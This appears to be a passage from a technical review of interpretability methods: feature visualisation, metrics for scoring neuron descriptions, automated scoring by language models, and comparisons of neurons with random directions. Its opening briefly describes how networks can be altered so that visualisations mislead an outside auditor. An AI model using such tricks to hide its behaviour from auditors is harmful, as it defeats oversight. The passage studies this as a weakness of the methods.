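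Their other method needs no classifier, because optimised images usually excite a neuron far more than any photograph does. They added components to a layer of ResNet-50, another vision network. These components stay at zero on photographs and switch on only at the much higher values that optimised images produce. All 512 neurons in the layer then had nearly identical visualisations, and the network's accuracy did not change. A company could in theory use such tricks to hide a network's behaviour from an outside auditor, though Geirhos and colleagues think this would rarely be plausible.

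Geirhos and colleagues therefore also tested an ordinary InceptionV1. They chose neurons in its last layer because each has a known class, such as cats. If a visualisation of the cat neuron shows what the network detects in photographs of cats, it should activate roughly the same neurons in earlier layers as those photographs do. They measured how similar the activations were on a scale where 1 is the similarity between photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes. The visualisations scored close to 0 through the first two thirds of the network, and their scores rose only in the last third.

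Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualisation does not explain how networks process natural images. Their test covers only the output neurons of one network, and an optimised image can excite the cat neuron by an unusual route while still showing something catlike. But the result undermines any attempt to infer how a photograph excites the neuron from how an optimised image looks. They recommend using optimised images to form hypotheses, not to confirm them, and always alongside dataset examples. They add that people can manipulate the top dataset examples too.

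### Wider samples and separate descriptions

Reading top examples from several datasets guards against the BERT illusion but requires more reading. With twenty examples from each of four datasets, the researcher has to read 80 examples per neuron and then reconcile up to four different labels. The datasets should include the kind of input the label will be used for. Top examples from Wikipedia, for instance, are of little use for a neuron meant to flag threats in private messages.

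A researcher can cover the middle of the range by dividing the activations into bands and reading a few random examples from each. This is easy to set up but makes the neuron harder to describe, since weaker examples often have less in common. A label that fits only the top band can still be useful if the researcher states that limit, for example "above an activation of 8, this neuron responds mostly to threats".

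Checking with human participants is expensive. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that their experiment would need more than 200,000 responses and cost about 25,000 dollars to cover the roughly 7,000 neurons of InceptionV1. Producing the optimised images also takes between two and 90 minutes for each batch on the graphics card they used. Researchers who want to describe many neurons therefore usually have a language model read the examples and write the descriptions.

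In *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues (2025) try to give polysemantic neurons more than one description. They take 1,000 text excerpts spread across the top 1 per cent of a neuron's average activations. A separate model turns each excerpt into a vector that reflects its meaning, and an algorithm sorts the vectors into five clusters. They then give a language model the 20 excerpts in each cluster that activate the neuron most, and it describes what those excerpts share. For one neuron in GPT-2 XL that earlier work had labelled "possibly monosemantic", the descriptions included quantities and time periods, personal experiences or opinions, and indefinite articles before nouns.

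The clusters depend on what the separate model represents as similar, which may not be what activates the neuron. If a neuron responded only to the word "a", the algorithm would still sort its excerpts into five groups, perhaps by topic, and the language model might describe five topics. Kopf and colleagues expect a neuron with a single concept to receive five similar descriptions, but that depends on the language model identifying the "a" in every group. With five descriptions, there is also a greater chance that one matches the neuron by luck, so a researcher should compare the best of them with the best of five descriptions written for random texts.

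Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *NeuronScope*, cluster descriptions instead of excerpts. A language model writes one broad description of a neuron's top examples and splits it into single conditions, and the system groups conditions that mean nearly the same thing. It then rewrites a description for each group over about five rounds, checking each version against the neuron's activations. They found an average of about 4.5 to 5.5 concepts per neuron in the layers they studied of Llama-3.1-8B, but only 2.2 to 2.5 in Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B. These counts depend partly on how the system splits and groups the conditions, so they do not directly measure how polysemantic each network is.

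Liu and colleagues acknowledge that repeated rewriting takes more computation than writing a single description, which may be too much to run on every neuron of a very large model. They also acknowledge that the results may depend on how varied the examples are. Both systems still start from strong activations, so a concept that excites a neuron only moderately may never reach the clustering step, no matter how many descriptions the neuron receives.

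## Scoring a description against everything the neuron does

A description written from a neuron's highest activations is a guess about all its other activations. To test the guess, a researcher takes a large sample of ordinary text, marks each token where the described concept is present and each token where the neuron is active, and counts how often the two coincide. The counts depend on the definition of "active", which may be any value above zero or any value above a threshold the researcher picks.

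Suppose the sample has a million tokens. The concept is present on 10,000 of them, the neuron is active on 20,000, and 4,000 belong to both groups.

| | Concept present | Concept absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron active | 4,000 | 16,000 | 20,000 |
| Neuron inactive | 6,000 | 974,000 | 980,000 |
| Total | 10,000 | 990,000 | 1,000,000 |

### Measures built from the four counts

Precision is the share of tokens activating the neuron that express the concept. Recall is the share of tokens expressing the concept that activate the neuron.

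precision = both / neuron active = 4,000 / 20,000 = 20%

recall = both / concept present = 4,000 / 10,000 = 40%

Precision tests the claim that the neuron responds only to the concept, and recall tests the claim that it responds whenever the concept is present. The concept is absent four out of five times this neuron responds, and the neuron fails to respond in six out of ten cases where the concept is present.

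Either number can be perfect while the neuron is useless. A neuron that is active on a single token has a precision of 100 per cent if that token carries the concept, and a neuron that is active on everything has a recall of 100 per cent. Intersection over union penalises both failures:

intersection over union = both / (neuron active or concept present) = 4,000 / 26,000 = 15%

Intersection over union (IoU) is the relevant score when someone calls N "the X neuron", because that name usually implies both claims. Many papers instead report the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is 27 per cent here. The two scores always rank descriptions in the same order, because F1 = 2·IoU / (1 + IoU).

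These measures only register whether the neuron is on or off. Correlation also takes account of how strongly it activates. If aᵢ is the activation on token i, cᵢ is 1 where the concept is present and 0 elsewhere, and ā and c̄ are their averages, then

r = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(cᵢ − c̄) / √(Σ(aᵢ − ā)² · Σ(cᵢ − c̄)²)

For a neuron whose value is 1 when active and 0 otherwise, the table gives r = 0.27. The correlation would be higher if the neuron activated more strongly on the 4,000 concept tokens than on the other 16,000. A high correlation is evidence that the activation rises and falls with the concept.

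The class selectivity index compares two averages, the mean activation on inputs with the concept (μ₁) and on inputs without it (μ₀):

index = (μ₁ − μ₀) / (μ₁ + μ₀)

If activations are never negative, the index is 0 when the averages are equal and 1 when the neuron never activates without the concept. In the example, the averages are 0.4 and 0.016, so the index is 0.92. This value supports only the basic response claim, that activation is higher on average when the concept is present.

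Researchers differ on which of the first two measures they call precision and which they call recall, as Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) point out in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*. The formulas above treat the neuron as a detector of the concept. Treating the description as a prediction of when the neuron will be active swaps the two names. Oikarinen and colleagues use this second convention, so high "recall" in their paper means that most of what activates the neuron fits the description.

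### Rare concepts and balanced tests

The same neuron has an index of 0.92 and a precision of 20 per cent. The index is much higher because it does not account for how rare the concept is. The neuron is active on 16,000 of the 990,000 tokens without the concept, a false-alarm rate of only 1.6 per cent. But tokens without the concept outnumber those with it by 99 to 1, so 80 per cent of the neuron's activations are false alarms.

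Many tests remove this imbalance by using equal numbers of each kind. Given 10,000 tokens with the concept and 10,000 without, the neuron would be active on 4,000 of the first and about 162 of the second. Its precision would be 4,000 / 4,162, or 96 per cent. With recall r, false-alarm rate f and a concept that is present on a fraction b of tokens,

precision = r·b / (r·b + f·(1 − b))

The neuron's precision is 96 per cent when b is one half, 20 per cent when b is 0.01, and 2.4 per cent when b is 0.001, which means the concept is present on one token in a thousand. Readers can use this formula to convert a precision measured on a balanced test into the precision in ordinary text.

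For a neuron that is either on or off, the class selectivity index equals twice the balanced precision minus 1, so it has the same limitation. Plain accuracy, the share of tokens on which the neuron's activity matches the concept's presence or absence, is misleading in another way. It is 97.8 per cent here, but a neuron that never activated would score 99 per cent.

The balanced figure supports the information claim, since a token has a 20 per cent chance of carrying the concept when the neuron is active and a 0.6 per cent chance when it is inactive. But it doesn't support a statement such as "when this neuron is active, the text contains a threat".

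One practical reason for using such tests is that recall is much harder to estimate than precision. To estimate precision, someone only has to read a few hundred tokens on which the neuron is active. The 6,000 tokens that this neuron misses, however, are scattered among 980,000 inactive ones, so a random sample of 1,000 inactive tokens would contain about six. At the usual 95 per cent level of confidence, finding six is compatible with a total of about 2,200 to 12,800 misses, and so with a recall between 24 and 65 per cent.

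### Supposed object detectors

In *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) applied several measures to the same neurons in AlexNet, a vision network from 2012. They ran the network on about 1.3 million photographs from 1,000 classes and kept the 721,536 that it classified correctly. One measure came from Zhou and colleagues, who in 2015 called a neuron an object detector if more than 75 per cent of the 60 images that activated it most showed the same kind of thing. Gale and colleagues approximated this by counting how many of the 60 belonged to one class.

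The measures gave very different results. Of the 2,239 neurons examined in one layer, 1,487 had a class selectivity index above 0.9, but only 14 had a precision above 0.9 on their top images. The highest index in the hidden layers was 0.94, but only 11 of that neuron's 100 top images belonged to the class in question. Another neuron scored 0.81 for both maypoles and chainsaws, but the most common class among its top images was orangutans.

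Two artificial cases show how the index can be misleading. A neuron that is silent on every image except one photograph of a bus has an index of 1 for buses, because its average activation on images without buses is zero. A neuron with an activation of 0.9 on every bus image and 0.8 on every other image separates the two groups perfectly, but its index is 0.1 / 1.7, or about 0.06.

High precision on top images can mislead too. One AlexNet neuron had 59 Monarch butterflies among its 60 top images, which makes it a butterfly detector by the 75 per cent criterion. But the data contained 1,241 Monarch butterflies, so recall for the top 60 images was 5 per cent, and 72 butterflies did not activate the neuron at all.

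Lowering the threshold raises recall but also produces many more false alarms. Gale and colleagues looked for the threshold with the largest gap between recall and the false-alarm rate. By their count, more than 99 per cent of the images above it were not Monarch butterflies. They call this share a "false alarm rate", though it is 1 minus precision. The data held about 580 other images for each butterfly, so a true false-alarm rate of 10 per cent would produce 58 false alarms per butterfly. Their choice of threshold ignores this rarity, which makes the result look especially bad, but no other threshold makes the neuron a good butterfly detector. Even the best neuron in the three layers they studied ranked only 8 per cent of the images in its class above every image from other classes.

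They also checked bus detectors in two other networks. Network Dissection, the automated labelling method, had marked these neurons as bus detectors because their intersection over union with labelled buses was at least 0.04. The test set had 300 buses among 100,000 images. None of the neurons had more than 58 buses among its top 100 images, and several had none.

Gale and colleagues conclude that these networks do not learn object detectors in their hidden layers. The evidence supports this if "detector" means a neuron that finds most buses and little else. But 58 of the top 100 images are labeled as buses, almost 200 times as many as chance would produce, and some of the others may show buses too, since the dataset gives each photograph only one label. Gale and colleagues accept that whether to call such neurons detectors is partly a matter of terminology. They suggest that the butterfly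 neuron responds to some unknown feature that is more common in Monarch butterflies than elsewhere. This is a reasonable claim about what the neuron responds to, and a much weaker one than calling it a butterfly detector.

### Scoring by language models

Marking a concept on a million tokens is too much work for people, so researchers have language models do it. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) introduced a method called simulation in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. GPT-4 first describes a neuron of the smaller model GPT-2 XL from text that activates it. The researchers ran GPT-2 XL on 50,000 excerpts and gave GPT-4 the 20 that activated the neuron most (Bau Lab, *Automated Interpretability*). A language model then receives only the description and new text and predicts the neuron's activation on each token. The score is the correlation between the predicted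 and actual activations.

They did this for all 307,200 neurons. In announcing the work, OpenAI, which makes GPT-4, reported that more than 1,000 descriptions scored 0.8 or higher. It took this to mean that, according to GPT-4, each explains most of its neuron's "top-activating behavior". That claim covers only the neuron's strongest activations. The test used ten excerpts per neuron, five chosen at random and five from the top of its range.

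Sampling the text that activates a neuron most strongly raises a description's score, because the description usually fits that text best. Suppose that, in the worked example, 900 of the 1,000 tokens that most activate the neuron carry the concept. Precision is then 90 per cent on those tokens, but only 16 per cent on the other 19,000 that activate it. A test that draws half its text from the strongest activations and half at random mostly measures the first figure. The random half seldom corrects this, because it may contain no weaker activations at all.

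Samples weighted toward the top excerpts also make it hard to detect descriptions that are too broad. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) imagine a neuron that responds only to "2000" but is described as responding to "the years 2000 and 2001". The top excerpts all contain "2000", so the test reveals the error only if "2001" appears in one of the five random excerpts. If one excerpt in a thousand contains "2001", the chance of that is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5 per cent, so the description would get a perfect score in nearly every test.

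They then checked 300 of the neurons whose descriptions had scored at least 0.8. For each neuron, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fitted the description and wrote sentences containing them, to test whether the neuron responded to what the description named. They also searched a large corpus for text on which the neuron was active, and GPT-3.5 judged whether that text fitted the description. In a manual check, more than 95 per cent of the sentences were valid.

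The neurons responded to 64 per cent of the phrases that fitted their descriptions, and only 50 per cent of the text that activated them fitted. The average F1 score was 0.56. A neuron described as responding to days of the week did not respond to "Thursday" in one sentence and was active in a different sentence, about Philadelphia.

Descriptions paired with randomly chosen neurons had an F1 score of zero, so GPT-4's descriptions did contain information about their neurons. Huang and colleagues counted any activation above zero, which is strict. A higher threshold would probably exclude some of the text that didn't fit the description, but more of the phrases that did fit would no longer count as activating the neuron. The simulation score had a correlation of −0.1 with F1. All 300 neurons had simulation scores between 0.8 and 1, and a weak correlation is to be expected in such a narrow range,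 but the result means that a score of 0.95 is no reason to trust a description more than one with a score of 0.82.

Some descriptions were too vague to score reliably. One was "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", which doesn't specify whether a question mark counts. More than 30 per cent of the descriptions contained the vague phrase "related to". Whoever marks the tokens has to decide what counts, and the same neuron can get quite different scores depending on how strictly they read the description.

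Two methods that take less compute use yes-or-no answers from the language model instead of predicted activations. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) used them to score learned features in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, and they work equally well for neurons. In detection, the model is given a description and labels whole passages as activating the feature or not. In fuzzing, it is given passages with certain tokens marked and labels the marks as right or wrong. For a feature described as responding to the American football position "tight end", one of their examples marks exactly those words, and another wrongly marks "about" and "men" in a sentence about coaches.

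Detection doesn't test whether a description names the right part of a passage. "Text about American football" might score nearly as well as "the words 'tight end'", because both pick out much the same passages. Researchers designed fuzzing to test the location as well. They often summarise the results of either method by the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, where 0.5 is chance. Like the balanced test, the AUC doesn't reflect how rare positive examples are.

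Simulation is particularly prone to giving high scores to descriptions that are too broad. EleutherAI, a research group that develops open tools for this kind of scoring, gives the example of a feature that is active on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". If the description says only that the feature is active on "stop", a model using it will predict activation on every "stop", and the description can still score high. The test needs many passages where "stop" follows other words to expose the error.

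### Removing and adding labels

A good measure should give a lower score when the description gets worse. Oikarinen and colleagues test for this in two ways. The missing-labels test removes the concept label from a random half of the inputs that have it. This imitates a description that is too narrow, such as "black cats" for a neuron that responds to all cats. The extra-labels test adds the label to randomly chosen inputs until twice as many inputs have it. This imitates a description that is too broad, such as "animals" for a neuron that responds to dogs.

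Applied to the million-token example, the tests give these values on average:

| Measure | Original labels | Half the labels removed | Labels doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 20% | 10% | 20.8% |
| Recall | 40% | 40% | 20.8% |
| Intersection over union | 15.4% | 8.7% | 11.6% |
| Correlation | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Class selectivity index | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| Accuracy | 97.8% | 97.9% | 96.8% |

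Precision rises slightly when the labels double, because about 160 of the 10,000 new labels happen to be on tokens where the neuron is active. Recall doesn't change when labels are removed, because the neuron is active on the same share of the remaining labeled tokens. Only intersection over union and correlation fall clearly in both tests.

Oikarinen and colleagues ran the tests on 18 measures, using vision and language models as well as ideal neurons that match a concept exactly. A measure passed if its score fell noticeably on more than 90 per cent of neurons in every version of both tests. Five passed: correlation, cosine similarity, F1, intersection over union, and the area under the precision-recall curve. Accuracy failed both tests. Precision failed the extra-labels test on every neuron. Recall and the difference between a neuron's average activation with and without the concept failed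 the missing-labels test. The area under the ROC curve failed one test or the other, depending on whether the neuron or the description counted as the prediction.

Rare concepts were again the main cause of failure. When a concept was present on more than about a tenth of inputs, every measure except precision could detect the extra labels. As the concept became rarer, the scores from the failing measures changed less and less, because a few thousand wrong labels are few compared with a million inputs that neither activate the neuron nor contain the concept.

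The way inputs are sampled can make a sound measure less reliable. Correlation passed both tests on random samples, but when half of the 50 inputs came from the top of the neuron's range, as in simulation, its score fell noticeably for only 60 per cent of neurons in the extra-labels test. The million-token example suggests why. Doubling the labels of a concept with a frequency of 1 per cent adds the label to about one in a hundred of the other tokens, so the 25 randomly chosen tokens include none of the new labels about 78 per cent of the time.

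A related problem arises when researchers use an image generator to produce examples of a concept and ordinary photographs as the examples without it. Some of those photographs will contain the concept anyway, so their labels are missing. Oikarinen and colleagues note that most such studies use measures that fail the missing-labels test. The faulty labels therefore don't distort the score, but the score also can't detect a description that is too narrow.

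Passing both tests is a minimum requirement. Oikarinen and colleagues also tested the measures on neurons whose concept they already knew, such as those in a network's last layer. They checked how consistently each measure scored correct pairs of neuron and description above incorrect ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect and guessing scores close to 0. Correlation scored highest at 0.88, followed by F1 and intersection over union at 0.81, recall at 0.80, precision at 0.67, and correlation on top-heavy samples at 0.66. Recall did almost as well as F1 despite failing a test, so a flawed measure can still help to choose between candidate labels, but its value shouldn't be taken as a measure of how well the chosen label fits.

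### Whether the scores repeat

Even a sound measure is of little use if the score changes whenever someone repeats the analysis. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) tested how stable scores are for features that sparse autoencoders learned from two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B. They changed one part of the procedure at a time and calculated what share of the variation in scores came from lasting differences between features. A value of 1 means every feature keeps its score, and they treat anything below 0.5 as poor. The first number in each cell is for Pythia and the second is for Apertus.

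| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice of activating examples | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 |
| Collection of texts | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 |
| Model that writes the description | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 |
| Wording of the description | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 |

Detection was the most stable method overall. Rewording a description changed its fuzzing score even when the meaning stayed the same, so van der Ben and colleagues advise against relying on fuzzing alone. But none of the methods gave consistent scores when the researchers drew different examples from the same texts. With simulation and detection, the ten best features in one draw overlapped with the ten best in another about as much as chance would predict, or less.

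Disagreement between scores on different texts is harder to interpret, because a feature that responds to computer code should score differently on Wikipedia. That doesn't explain why scores also disagreed between two collections of general web text. But agreement can be low because the features hardly differ in quality, so even small errors change their order. The study used a single scoring model, one layer of each network and at most 267 features per condition, so the exact numbers may not hold for other set-ups.

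Averages over many features are much steadier. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) ran an automated description test on one autoencoder five times with different random seeds. The average score was 0.839 and varied by only about 0.004. But the test could not reliably tell four similar autoencoders apart. Chanin also could not check it against known concepts, because the artificial data used to check other tests this way contains no natural language. The average can therefore be stable even when the scores for individual features are badly wrong, and a claim about one neuron depends on its individual score. Scoring the neuron's description on several random draws and reporting both the mean and the spread would show how far to trust the score.

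Another check takes text on which a feature is active and rewrites it without changing its meaning. If the description refers to the meaning, the feature should stay active, and any failure to do so is a miss that top examples would never reveal. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) applied this check to autoencoders trained on GPT-2. Features that were active on between 0.5 and 5 per cent of the data stayed active after 65 per cent of rewrites in a small autoencoder and 58.5 per cent in a larger one. Features that were active on at least half of the data stayed active after more than 95 per cent in both. Most of the drop in the larger autoencoder came from allowing more features to be active at once, which left many rare ones only just strong enough to be included. A feature that responds to a particular word should switch off when a rewrite removes that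 word, so switching off is evidence against the description "requests to stop" but not against "the word 'stop'".

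## Comparing the neuron with random directions

The score of a neuron's description means little without knowing how random directions in the same layer score. If a neuron's description has an F1 of 0.56 and random directions, each with its own description, average 0.55, the description may fit the neuron, but only about as well as a typical random direction's description fits that direction. Szegedy and colleagues made this comparison in 2013 using only images. Later researchers added scores, and their results depended on the layer, the score used and the kind of random direction.

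### The 2013 experiment

Szegedy and colleagues started from the usual way of reading a neuron. They wrote φ(x) for the activation vector that a layer produces for image x, and I for a set of images that the network had not seen in training. To interpret neuron i, researchers look at the images that reach or come close to the maximum

x′ = argmax ⟨φ(x), eᵢ⟩, for x in I

Here ⟨ , ⟩ is the dot product, eᵢ is neuron i's own axis, and argmax picks the image with the highest value. The control changes one symbol. A random direction v takes the place of eᵢ:

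x′ = argmax ⟨φ(x), v⟩, for x in I

They did this first with a convolutional network trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, using images from its test set. They then repeated it with AlexNet, using the validation set of ImageNet, the photograph collection AlexNet was trained on. For MNIST, the paper shows captioned rows of top images, four for neurons and four for random directions. One neuron's row is captioned "sensitive to lower round stroke", and one random direction's row is captioned "sensitive to right, upper round stroke". The photographs in each AlexNet row also seem to belong together, for both single neurons and random directions.

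Szegedy and colleagues judged the rows of images by eye. They gave no score for how alike the images in a row were and no count of the directions that failed to produce a coherent row. They also didn't use judges who were unaware of which rows came from neurons. They cautioned that top images do not explain what the layer does on the rest of its inputs.

### From matching pictures to a claim about the space

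Their conclusion, that the space of activations as a whole carries the meaning, needs four premises:

1. The top images of a neuron share a recognisable property.
2. The top images of a random direction share a property that is just as recognisable.
3. If neurons were better places to look for meaning than other directions, their top images would look more coherent.
4. If neurons are no better than random directions, the meaning lies in the space as a whole.

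The published rows support the claims about what the images look like, but only for those rows. A viewer would notice if random directions produced jumbled rows, but not if random directions produced coherent rows 70 per cent of the time and neurons did so 90 per cent of the time.

A bigger assumption is that better directions would have more coherent top images. This assumption fails if almost every direction in a layer has coherent top images for reasons unrelated to the direction. Two directions could then both have coherent top images even if one was worse than the other.

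The last premise leaves out superposition, in which each concept in a layer has a definite direction but neurons and random directions could be equally poor guides to those concepts. The experiment does establish the narrower but still useful point that a coherent row of top images is not evidence that the neuron is special.

### Why a random direction gives coherent top examples

This happens because of how a trained network groups its inputs. In an artificial example, a layer has 100 dimensions and receives 1,000 images from each of ten classes. Each class's average activation vector has length 30, and the ten averages are at right angles to one another. Each image's vector is its class average plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1 in every coordinate.

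A random direction v has length 1, so its 100 squared coordinates add up to 1 and a typical coordinate is about 0.1 in size. This holds however the axes are rotated, so we can rotate them to make the first ten point along the class averages. The value of each class average along v is then 30 times one coordinate of v, and the ten values spread around zero with a standard deviation of about 3. The noise along v still has a standard deviation of 1, because v has length 1.

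Among ten draws from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3, the highest is about 4.6 on average and the second highest about 3.0. The ten highest images of the leading class have noise above 2.3, so they lie above 6.9. An image from the runner-up class would need noise of 3.9 to reach that level, which happens about once in 20,000 images, and the class has only 1,000. The top ten examples will therefore nearly always come from a single class, and a viewer who sees ten photographs of buses, for example, will label the direction "buses".

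The gap between the two leading classes varies across random directions. It is less than 0.5 in about a quarter of them, and when it is exactly 0.5, about two of the top ten images come from the second class. Mixed rows like this are easy to describe with an "or", and Szegedy and colleagues wrote such captions for both kinds of direction. They described one neuron as responding to an "upper round stroke, or lower straight stroke", and one random direction as responding to an "upper straight stroke, or lower round stroke". The neuron's row contains almost all twos, as does the row for another random direction, which the caption describes as sensitive to a "lower left loop". The captions thus describe the same digit in two different ways, although "twos" would have described both rows.

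The top examples are more coherent when the classes lie farther apart. If the class averages had length 3 instead of 30, their values along v would spread by only 0.3, and only about three of the top ten images would come from the leading class. The direction is equally random in both cases, so the difference comes from how the data are grouped.

Like the random direction, a direction that points straight at one class average has top examples from a single class. But along that direction, the images of the class have values around 30 and all others have values around 0, so a threshold of 15 separates them perfectly. Along the random direction, a threshold of 3.8, halfway between the two leading classes, includes about 790 of the leading class's 1,000 images and about 250 images from other classes. Someone could tell the two directions apart by scoring images across the full range of values,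 but not by looking only at the top ten.

The example also shows that the 2013 conclusion is partly right. The random direction carries information about the classes, as nearly every direction in this layer does. A neuron in the layer could carry the same amount even if training did nothing specific to that neuron.

### Network Dissection and the rotated layer

Bau and colleagues replaced the viewer with a measurement. Network Dissection compares each channel with the marked areas, or masks, of 1,197 concepts. For each channel k of a network, they found the threshold Tₖ that the channel's activation exceeds at only 0.5 per cent of all positions in all images:

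P(aₖ > Tₖ) = 0.005

A channel's activation map is coarser than the image, so the researchers enlarged it to the size of the mask and marked every pixel above the threshold. They computed the intersection over union of the marked pixels and the mask over the whole dataset. A channel counts as a detector for the concept if this value exceeds 0.04. If it passes for several concepts, it gets the label with the highest value. A layer's score is the number of different concepts among its channels' labels, which they call unique detectors.

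The 0.04 cut-off is low. If the marked pixels and the mask cover equal areas, an intersection over union of 0.04 means that they overlap on less than 8 per cent of each area. Bau and colleagues report that other cut-offs change the number of detectors but not the order of the networks. The measure is therefore better suited to comparing layers than to confirming that a single label is correct.

Bau and colleagues scored the 256 channels in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to recognise 205 kinds of scene. They then drew a random rotation Q, uniformly from all rotations of a 256-dimensional space, and scored the 256 coordinates of Qφ(x) in the same way. Each coordinate is the value along a random direction, and the 256 directions are at right angles to one another. The coordinates had 80 per cent fewer unique detectors than the channels. When Bau and colleagues applied only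 part of the rotation, the number of unique detectors decreased as the rotation grew.

The rotation removes no information from the layer, because Qᵀ undoes Q. If g is the part of the network that turns the layer's activations into an answer, then g(Qᵀr) gives the same answer for every image from the rotated vector r = Qφ(x). The number of nameable axes in a layer can therefore change without affecting how well the layer distinguishes scenes.

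Both results can be true, because the two experiments ask for different things. Szegedy and colleagues looked for any resemblance among the top images and named it afterwards. Bau and colleagues required a match with one listed concept, in the right part of the image. Suppose that lamps, beds, curtains and other furnishings each cover 0.5 per cent of all pixels, and that each has a channel that marks it exactly. These channels have an intersection over union of 1. A mixed direction whose marked pixels are divided equally among k kinds of furnishing overlaps each of them on 0.5/k per cent of the pixels, so for each one

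intersection over union = (0.5/k) / (1 − 0.5/k) = 1 / (2k − 1)

Network Dissection labels a direction with a concept only if their intersection over union, the area they share divided by the total area they cover, is above 0.04. Suppose a direction's active area is split equally among several kinds of object, and each kind covers as much area in total as the direction does. With two kinds, the score for each is a third. With 13 kinds it is 0.04, so the direction gets none of these labels. The images that activate it most could still look alike, since lamps, beds and curtains appear in the same rooms.

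The 80 per cent figure counts different concepts, so it also depends on how many rotated directions share a label. A layer with 100 directions that all match "sky" has one unique detector. The figure therefore shows that random directions together match far fewer concepts than the neurons do, but it doesn't give the share of random directions that match a listed concept.

The list also limits what can count as a concept. Bau and colleagues acknowledge that a channel gets a low score if it responds to something people would recognise but that isn't on the list. For each channel, they showed raters 15 image regions that activated it strongly and asked whether a given phrase described most of them.

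| | Lowest layer | Highest layer |
|---|---|---|
| Channels that raters found interpretable | 57 of 96 | 194 of 256 |
| Phrases written by people that a second group accepted | 82% | 91% |
| Network Dissection labels that raters accepted | 37% | 71% |

In the lowest layer, then, the list lacked a good label for most of the channels that people could describe. In a middle layer, the method labelled one channel "crosswalk" where a person had written "horizontal lines". Such omissions may affect random directions more than neurons, if the patterns in random directions are harder to describe in a single English word. For example, the list would certainly not include "upper straight stroke, or lower round stroke". Raters could test this by judging a mix of top images from neurons and rotated directions, without knowing which were which.

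### Comparisons in language models

Bolukbasi and colleagues ran much the same test on BERT in 2021 while studying neurons that seem to change meaning between datasets. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, reports the results. Annotators read sets of sentences from four collections of text and said whether they saw a pattern.

| Sentences chosen by | Sets with a pattern |
|---|---|
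| Highest values on 25 neurons of the last layer | 80% |
| Highest values along 33 random directions | 82% |
| Random choice (29 sets) | 14% |

Annotators found patterns in 14 per cent of the random sets, whose sentences had not been selected by any direction. Their tendency to see patterns therefore explains only a small part of the 82 per cent for random directions. Most of the patterns were really in the sentences, just as the top images in the layer with ten classes did belong together. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute these patterns partly to the separate regions that the collections occupy in BERT's space and to the similarity of neighbouring sentences.

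The study tested few directions and reported no confidence intervals. If each neuron and direction counts once, then with samples this small the true difference could be as large as about 20 points in favour of either neurons or random directions. The results therefore do not prove that BERT's neurons are no better than random directions. They do show that a pattern an annotator sees in a neuron's top sentences is almost no evidence that the neuron is special.

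Cunningham and colleagues used simulation scores, rather than impressions, to compare neuron axes, random directions and the features of a sparse autoencoder. They worked mainly on Pythia-70M's residual stream, the running vector that each layer reads and adds to. They scored each direction on five top-activating and five random text fragments, and set negative values on the axes and random directions to zero. The autoencoder's features scored far higher than the rest in the early layers, but their lead had almost disappeared by the last layer. The axes of the residual stream were no more interpretable than random directions.

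An earlier write-up from the same project, *autointerp finds sparse coding beats alternatives*, had at first found instead that the axes in one layer of the residual stream clearly beat random directions and did as well as the learned features. This result came from mixing top and random fragments. Some axes had high values throughout a fragment, for example in text made up largely of numbers, and a description such as "numeric values, sequences, and lists" was enough to tell those fragments from random ones. The description did not explain which tokens within a fragment had the higher values.

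An invented example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose an axis averages 8 on the top fragments and 1 on the random ones, with a standard deviation of 1 within each group, and the description leads the model to predict 10 for every token in the top fragments and 0 for every other token. The correlation is 3.5 / √(3.5² + 1), or 0.96, even though the prediction never varies within a fragment. When the write-up scored top and random fragments separately, the learned features scored higher than the axes and the random directions on both sets of fragments. The axes' lead over random directions may still reflect something real about whole fragments, but it doesn't support a claim about particular words.

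OpenAI's original work on simulation also tested directions. Bills and colleagues started with a random direction in layer 10 of GPT-2 XL and had GPT-4 describe it. They then adjusted the direction to raise the correlation between its values and those predicted from the description, and repeated both steps. According to Bau Lab, the resulting directions averaged 0.718, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons. The directions scored higher than about 98.5 per cent of the neurons. But they were no longer random, because the procedure had optimised them for this score, which it had not done for the neurons. The result shows that layer 10 contains directions that are much easier to describe than its neurons, but it doesn't estimate how an ordinary random direction would score.

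*Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues, 2023) automated the judgement that Szegedy and colleagues had made by eye. It scored each direction by the average similarity, as measured by a second network, of the five images with the highest values along that direction. The paper compared 256 neurons of ResNet-50 with directions given by the centres of clusters of activation vectors. The cluster directions scored higher than the neurons, as expected from the geometry, because clustering groups inputs that have similar activation vectors in the layer.

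They drew no random directions, but they added up the activity of every pair of neurons in the layer and compared the index for the sum with that of the better neuron. Most sums scored lower, but this doesn't show that mixing neurons destroys meaning. If the scores of both neurons and their sum all came from the same distribution, the sum would be the best of the three only a third of the time, so two thirds of the differences would be negative even if mixing did no harm. A fair test would compare the sum with one neuron picked at random from the pair.

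The comparisons so far don't support a general rule about neurons and random directions. In a convolutional layer, neurons matched a list of concepts much better than random directions did. They did no better in BERT's last layer or in Pythia's residual stream, where no activation function acts on each neuron separately.

### Which random directions to draw

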